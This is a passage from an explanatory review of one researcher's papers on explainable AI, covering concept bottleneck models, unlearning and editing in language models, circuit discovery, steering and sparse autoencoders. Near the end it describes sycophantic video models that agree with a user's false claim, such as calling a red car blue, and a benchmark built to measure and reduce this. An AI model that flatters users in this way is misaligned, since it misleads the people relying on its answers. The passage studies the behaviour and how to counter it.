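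The method helped with some ways of drawing heat maps but not others. On a second transformer, DeiT, the share rose from 68% to 79% with the heat maps that Hu and colleagues used, but fell from 66% to 60% with raw attention weights. Running time rose more than tenfold in some cases. Kurek and colleagues therefore disagreed with the original paper's description of the method as efficient and promising for large-scale use.

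Several of the original figures for competing methods were higher than those Kurek and colleagues obtained. GradCAM, a common method, scored 0.58 in the original and 0.42 in the reproduction on a measure of overlap with the outlines. Kurek and colleagues also noted that the original scores rise in steady steps from each method to the next, a pattern they did not see in their own. They suspected that newer code explained the gaps. Hu's team had told them that the public code was out of date and that the paper's version would follow, but they never received it. When they wrote, Hu's team had not answered a second email, sent in April 2025.

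Kurek and colleagues could not verify either of the two theorems they examined as stated. The first, which gives a condition under which the predicted class cannot change, fails in a borderline case, but replacing "at most" with "less than" repairs it. The second specifies how much noise is enough. Its proof uses the smallest divergence that preserves the top patches, when it needs the smallest one that disturbs them. Kurek and colleagues substituted an earlier result by other researchers, but their corrected theorem also seems to contain a slip, because it sets a maximum for the noise where the argument requires a minimum.

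Their most basic objection is to the word "faithful". The definition covers only stability, so they would call the result a robust vision transformer. That name fairly describes what the theorems cover. The erasing tests go beyond stability, but they are experiments on particular images and provide no guarantee.

### Models that answer through concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids part of this problem by building the explanation into the calculation. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, for example, might first use a network to score ten concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification. A second step, usually linear, then turns the ten scores into a grade. If the model has missed a bone spur, a doctor can correct that score and see how the grade changes.

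The second step is faithful by design because the grade depends only on the concept scores. The first step is as opaque as any other network and could rely on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's printed label. These models also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks and require experts to label the concepts in every training image.

Two of Hu's papers try to reduce the labelling. *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents Med-MICN, a system in which GPT-4V, a model that handles text and images, proposes the concepts and a medical image model decides which of them each image shows. Med-MICN then gives concept scores, a heat map and a logical rule, so that a doctor can compare the three. A rule might be that a lung image shows COVID if it has hazy patches called ground-glass opacities and no solid area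 filling a whole lobe. To gain accuracy, however, Med-MICN also passes the original image features to the final step, so its answer can depend on information outside the concepts. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a small set of images with expert labels. Each remaining image gets a weighted average of the labels of the most similar images, and training brings these labels into line with a second set based on where each concept appears in the image. When experts labelled only 10% of the images, concept accuracy was 2.44% lower on average than that of the best competitor trained on fully labelled data, and accuracy on the final task was 3.93% lower.

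### Correcting a model without retraining

A doctor who corrects a concept score fixes one diagnosis, but the model may repeat the mistake with the next patient. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) aimed to correct the model itself. Their method allows three kinds of edit: correcting individual concept labels in the training data, removing a concept, and removing whole training examples. The obvious way to make any of these edits is to change the data and retrain the model, which took them about five hours for the knee X-rays.

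They estimate the result with influence functions instead. Training has found the parameters θ with the lowest total error. Removing one example shifts this minimum slightly, to about

θ + H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the removed example's error and H describes how sharply the total error curves around θ. For a simple case, take the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is the number with the smallest total squared distance from all four. It is 4. Removing the 10 gives an estimate of 2.5, while the correct answer is 2. The estimate is poor because one number out of four is a large change. With a thousand numbers, the error would usually be negligible.

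A concept bottleneck model needs two such estimates, because any change to the concept network also changes the input to the second step. Hu and colleagues first estimate the new concept network, then use its outputs to estimate the new second step. Removing a concept is also difficult because the old and new models have different numbers of parameters. The researchers keep the concept's place but set its values to zero, so that it adds nothing to a linear calculation, and then delete the place at the end.

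The formula assumes that the error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which deep networks do not have. Hu and colleagues therefore replace H with an approximation that is always invertible and faster to compute. It matters a good deal. After the removal of 3% of the knee data, the direct formula gave an F1 score of 0.847, compared with 0.880 for the approximation and 0.881 for retraining. The results for the approximation on the knee X-rays were:

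| Edit | F1, retrained | F1, estimated | Minutes, retrained | Minutes, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concept labels | 0.8825 | 0.8808 | 297.77 | 2.36 |
| Remove a concept | 0.8448 | 0.8403 | 258.84 | 2.36 |
| Remove training examples | 0.8811 | 0.8797 | 319.37 | 2.50 |

Across these X-rays and two other data sets, of birds and celebrity faces, the estimate was 110 to 148 times as fast as retraining. The close F1 scores are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because a random 3% of the examples has little effect on a model, and an unedited model would probably score about the same. Removing concepts is a harder test because it changes the score noticeably. On the bird data, removing up to ten of the most influential concepts lowered F1 by more than 0.025, and the estimate stayed within 0.005 of retraining.

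Hu and colleagues also checked whether removed examples leave traces, using a membership inference attack, which is meant to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given example. The average score was 0.0635 for 200 training images of birds and 0.0495 for 200 unseen images. After the edit removed the 200 training images, their score fell to 0.0521, about four fifths of the way to the score for unseen images. A patient who wanted a record removed would have to rely on this one attack being a good enough test, whereas differential privacy limits what any attack can reveal. Lin and colleagues have since extended the method from three settings to four.

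## Unlearning, editing and steering language models

A language model holds its facts somewhere among billions of weights, not in a list of named concepts that a doctor could correct. Anyone who wants to remove or change a fact therefore needs to know where the model stores it and how it retrieves it. Several of Hu's papers on useful XAI look for that knowledge and then try to act on it. Other researchers led these papers, and Hu is listed anywhere from third to last among the authors.

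A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word in a text and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds information from other words, and a component called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds stored knowledge. The MLP compares the list with many learned patterns and gives each pattern a coefficient, which is high if the pattern fits. Each pattern also has a value vector, a fixed list of numbers that carries the stored content. The MLP multiplies each value vector by its coefficient and adds up the results.

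### What fine-tuning leaves behind

The usual way to make a model unlearn a subject is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that discourages answers about it. A model fine-tuned to unlearn Harry Potter may fail every question about it, but its answers alone cannot show whether the knowledge is gone. Fine-tuning could have changed the value vectors, which store the knowledge, or only the coefficients and the attention, which retrieve it.

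Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested these possibilities. Yihuai Hong led the work, and Hu was third of six authors. They used two techniques:

- **Activation patching** records the numbers that one model computes on a text, its activations, and inserts them into another model while it runs.
- **Parameter restoration** copies chosen weights from the original model back into the altered one.

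If restoring one component brings a lost answer back, the change in that component had helped to suppress it.

The models were LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. For each, the team chose ten well-known subjects, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, and collected thousands of passages about them from OLMo's training data and from a replica of LLaMA's. They applied two common unlearning methods, then restored one component at a time in five neighbouring layers. Their recovery score is

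1 − (distance from the original after restoring) / (distance before restoring),

where distance is the mean squared difference between the scores that two models give to every possible next word or word fragment. A score of 1 means that the model answers exactly as it did before unlearning.

Restoring attention in one layer also changes the coefficients in later layers. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version that held the other components fixed:

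| Component restored | Recovery score | Score with the others held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 (LLaMA), 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients, last layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Attention and coefficients | Above 0.9 | – |

Fine-tuning barely changed the stored content. It mostly changed the coefficients in the last few layers, and with the old coefficients restored, the altered model's own value vectors produced nearly the old answers. Hong and colleagues concluded that these methods change how a model retrieves knowledge but do not erase that knowledge. One weakness of the test is that the restored coefficients come from the original model, which has already computed the answer by its last layers, so some of the recovered knowledge may have come from the coefficients.

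In tests of four unlearning methods, the team also found that as the answers about the target subjects drifted from the originals, the answers to unrelated questions did too.

Hong and colleagues had no model trained without data about the subjects, so they could not say how such a model would score. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses a model trained without the data as the standard, and turns patching into a general score for how much forgotten knowledge is still recoverable.

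### Facts that reappear in the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that has unlearned where a man lives may no longer answer "Japan", but its reasoning may still mention that he lives in Tokyo. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies this leakage in models that handle both images and text. Hongji Li led the work, and Hu was the last of seven authors.

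They built a benchmark, RMLLMU-Bench, that checks the model's reasoning in two ways. One check searches for the forgotten fact word for word, and the other uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether the reasoning implies it. Leakage is the average of the two rates. For Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, it was 82.4% before unlearning. MMUnlearner, a method for models that handle images, lowered it only to 75.9%. R²MU, a method for reasoning models, lowered it to 66.2% but damaged the reasoning, sometimes leaving the model repeating "wait".

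Li and colleagues' own method, R-MUSE, adjusts the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It compares activations when the model recalls a fact with those when it declines to answer, and finds the main direction in which they differ. It does this for the reasoning as well as the answer. R-MUSE also compares step-by-step solutions with direct answers to find the directions that support reasoning in general, and removes these from the adjustment. It makes no adjustment for questions that seem unrelated to the forgotten facts.

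R-MUSE lowered leakage to 48.2%. Accuracy on one set of questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 60.7% to 32.5%, while accuracy on the people to be kept went from 54.1% to 54.0%. When Li and colleagues left the reasoning out of the first comparison, leakage rose to 76%, so the answer alone was a poor indicator of what needed changing.

R-MUSE suppresses knowledge rather than unlearning it, by the 2024 paper's standard. All the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the adjustment. R-MUSE could still be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but leakage of nearly half would be too much for most privacy requests.

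Later work has confirmed the problem more firmly than the remedy. *LEMUR* (2026) also found that methods aimed at the answer barely reduced leakage in the reasoning, and reported far lower leakage with its own method. RMLLMU-Bench's reasoning data were not public when *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) was submitted, so that paper built its own version.

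Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, raised broader doubts about tests of unlearning in models that handle images. Many tests lack held-out questions, so a method can pass by suppressing particular examples instead of the concept. Many also use invented facts that the researchers had just taught the model, and apply the same training settings to methods that need different ones. When Chew and colleagues corrected these problems, some earlier conclusions no longer held. RMLLMU-Bench, however, has a separate test set, on which R-MUSE lowered leakage from 75.6% to 45.5%.

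### Why an edited fact may not carry through

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly, but it can miss some of the places where the model retrieves a fact. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model edited to say that the capital of Spain is Hartford. The model answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. Zhuoran Zhang led the paper. Hu was fifth of six authors and marks herself as its corresponding author.

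The team looked for the cause in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which decodes the model's internal state at a middle layer as if it were the final output. In two-step questions, traces of the unstated country peaked at layers 15 to 17, and traces of the final answer at layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the traces of the country made the answer less likely, most clearly at layers 17 to 19. Suppressing an unrelated word had no comparable effect.

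By contrast, earlier research had found that when a question names Spain directly, the model retrieves the fact in its early MLP layers, at the word "Spain". Editing methods build on this finding, and PMET, one of the best, changes layers 3 to 8. With the Picasso question, the model identifies Spain only after those layers, so it retrieves the old capital from deeper, unedited ones.

If this account is right, an edit should work when the edited fact comes first in the chain and fail when it comes second. After editing with PMET, GPT-J answered 64.3% of questions correctly when the edited fact came first, as in "Who is the mayor of the capital of Spain?", but only 2.9% when it came second.

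The remedy, IFMET, first edits the early layers with a direct prompt, such as "The capital city of Spain is", and then edits layers 16 to 20 with a two-step prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On about 3,000 questions of two to four steps, accuracy rose from 17.0% with PMET to 31.0% with IFMET. When the edited facts came at the end of the chain, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 35.2%.

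Both the two-step prompt and the deeper layers mattered in the second edit. On a smaller set of questions, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET 28.4%. Using the direct prompt in the deeper layers gave 17.7%, and using the two-step prompt in the early layers gave 15.1%. This is good evidence that the explanation led to the improvement, because longer prompts or extra editing alone would not have produced it.

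The two-step prompts use the same kinds of relation as the test questions, which may have made the test easier. But on another model, LLaMA-2-7B, prompts that the model wrote itself worked almost as well (26.9% compared with 28.4%).

IFMET still fails on more than two thirds of the questions, and about a fifth of the time the model gives the old answer. On the smaller set, 69.9% of neighbouring facts, which should stay unchanged, survived an edit with IFMET, compared with 78.6% with PMET. An edit took 9.7 seconds on GPT-J instead of 5.0.

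Many real questions are also harder than chains of single facts, because they may have several correct answers or combine several conditions. *COMPKE*, a 2025 benchmark led by Keyuan Cheng with Hu as second-to-last author, has 11,924 such questions. One editing method, MeLLo, scored 39.5% with GPT-4o-mini but only 3.8% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

### Finding circuits with gradients

The editing paper traced one kind of question through a model by hand. Circuit discovery is an attempt to automate this tracing. It treats the model as a network of connected components and searches for the few connections that a task needs.

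If a text says that Amy and Laura buy a snack and that Laura then decides to hand it to someone, but stops before the name, a language model should continue with "Amy". Replacing the second "Laura" with "Nicholas" makes "Amy" and "Laura" about equally likely. Researchers can patch the activations from this corrupted text into one connection at a time and measure how much the preference for "Amy" falls. Even GPT-2 Small, from 2019, has 32,491 connections. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the computation needed for patching grows in proportion to the number of components, and that gradients offer a fast approximation.

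The simplest version, EAP, multiplies the difference between the original and corrupted activations by the gradient, which is the slope of the output at one point. Scoring all the connections takes only three passes through the model. But the slope at one point can miss the effect of a larger change. Suppose the output stays at 1 as an activation falls from 1 to 0.8, drops to 0 as the activation falls further to 0.2, and stays at 0 below that. The slope at the start is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero, even though corrupting it changes the output from 1 to 0.

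A later method, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points on a straight line between the two activations. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that this line can still include long stretches where the slope is close to zero, which they call saturation. In their example, these were the first and last fifths of the line. Their method, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output for the corrupted sentence. Lin Zhang led the paper, and Hu was fifth of eight authors.

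On a straight line, the average slope times the distance gives the true change once there are enough points, flat stretches included. EAP-GP keeps this formula but bends the path, so it loses that guarantee and has to prove itself in experiments. In the main test, each method kept only 2.5% of the connections in GPT-2 Small, and all the others carried corrupted activations. A score of 100% means that the remaining circuit does the task as well as the whole model:

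| Method | Names task | Seconds | Years task | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 | 96.3% | 11.7 |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 | 97.6% | 44.3 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 | 99.8% | 210.7 |

The names task is the one with Amy and Laura. In the years task, the model has to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a later year. The gain is large on the names task and small on the years task, where the older methods left little room for improvement.

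EAP-GP and EAP-IG both used five points, but EAP-GP took almost five times as long. A fairer comparison would have given EAP-IG the same amount of time, enough for about 20 points. Lin Zhang and colleagues also compared the circuits with ones researchers had mapped by hand. EAP-GP matched these better than the other methods did on the years task, but had at most a slight advantage on the names task. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is small by current standards.

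### Steering several traits at once

Steering requires only a direction in the model's activations, not a full circuit. In the simplest form, researchers average the activations for truthful answers, subtract the average for false ones, and add the difference to the activations while the model runs. Adding a second direction, such as one for fairness, can undo part of the first one's effect.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to keep such traits apart with a method called MSRS. Xinyan Jiang and Lin Zhang led the work jointly, and Hu was last of seven authors. MSRS first finds directions that all the traits share. It then gives each trait its own directions, at right angles to the shared ones and to those of the other traits. A trait whose activations vary in more ways gets more directions.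 MSRS changes an activation h to

h + Rᵀ · m(h) · (Wh + b − Rh).

R holds the directions, so Rh is the activation's current position along them. Wh + b is a target position that the method learns from examples, and m(h) is a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each direction. If the current position along one direction is 2, the target is 5 and the weight is 0.5, the activation moves to 3.5 along that direction. The method doesn't change the model's own weights.

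On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MSRS raised a truthfulness score from 27.5 to 34.9 and accuracy on a social bias test from 60.8% to 64.5%. ITI, an older steering method, did slightly better on truthfulness, at 36.5, but cut the score for refusing unsafe requests from 0.491 to 0.280. MSRS raised that score to 0.529, but putting examples in the prompt gave 0.521, and the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between runs.

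The separation also has limits. Jiang and colleagues combined up to ten traits and found the largest average gain with two or three. With nine or ten, some traits showed no improvement over the unsteered model or got worse. They attributed this to the shared directions, where strong traits such as refusal crowded out weaker ones.

### Cultural features and the claim of causal evidence

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations x from a much larger set of features. Its training minimizes

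‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖a‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and ‖a‖₁ is the total strength of the features. The penalty λ keeps most features at zero, so that each active one may stand for a single idea.

In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Chenye Zou, Difan Jiao and Hu used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to particular cultures. Zou led the work, and Hu was the last author. They found features that stayed the same when a question was reworded or the type of task changed. Removing these features made the model worse at tasks that depend on culture, and strengthening them changed the cultural knowledge in its output. The paper describes this as "the first causal evidence" that language models encode cultural knowledge as separate structures of meaning rather than as surface patterns.

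The researchers changed the features and the output changed, which justifies the word "causal" for the effect on behaviour. The stability under rewording also counts against the features merely tracking certain words. The claim about separate structures is less well supported, because a sparse autoencoder is trained to use few active features and will tend to produce separate ones even if the model's knowledge is more entangled. A stronger test would train several autoencoders, check whether they find the same cultural features, and compare those features with directions found without an autoencoder.

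The unlearning experiments show why an effect on behaviour is weak evidence about where or how a model stores knowledge. Restoring attention recovered much of the lost output, but most of that effect disappeared when Hong and colleagues held the coefficients fixed.

"First" is true only in a narrow sense. Zou, Jiao and Hu acknowledge that others had already identified "cultural neurons". Hu had also intervened on autoencoder features before. In a 2025 paper led by Junchi Yao, on which Hu was fourth of six authors, the team found features that make a model repeat itself and reduced the repetition by switching them off. The combination of culture, autoencoder features and interventions in both directions may be new.

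### Video models that agree with the user

If a video shows a red car and the user insists that it is blue, a sycophantic model will call it blue. *Flattery in Motion*, another 2026 paper, introduced ViSE, the first benchmark for this behaviour in video models. ViSE varies the form of the question, the way the user misleads the model and the visual task. Wenrui Zhou led the work, and Hu was seventh of eight authors.

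The team also proposed two potential ways to reduce sycophancy, neither of which needs training. One selects the most informative frames, so that the model has better evidence against the user's claim. The other steers the model's activations away from agreement. Steering suits sycophancy better than unlearning does, because the aim is to change behaviour, not to remove a stored fact.

### The hundredfold saving

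Hu writes on her research page that explainable AI can help align language models with graphs, which are data about items and the links between them, "reducing time and costs by 100X". She does not name the task, the paper or the method she is comparing with, so the figure could refer to training the model, running it or preparing the data. She reports a similar speed-up in her work on editing concept bottleneck models, but that work does not involve graphs, so it cannot support this claim.
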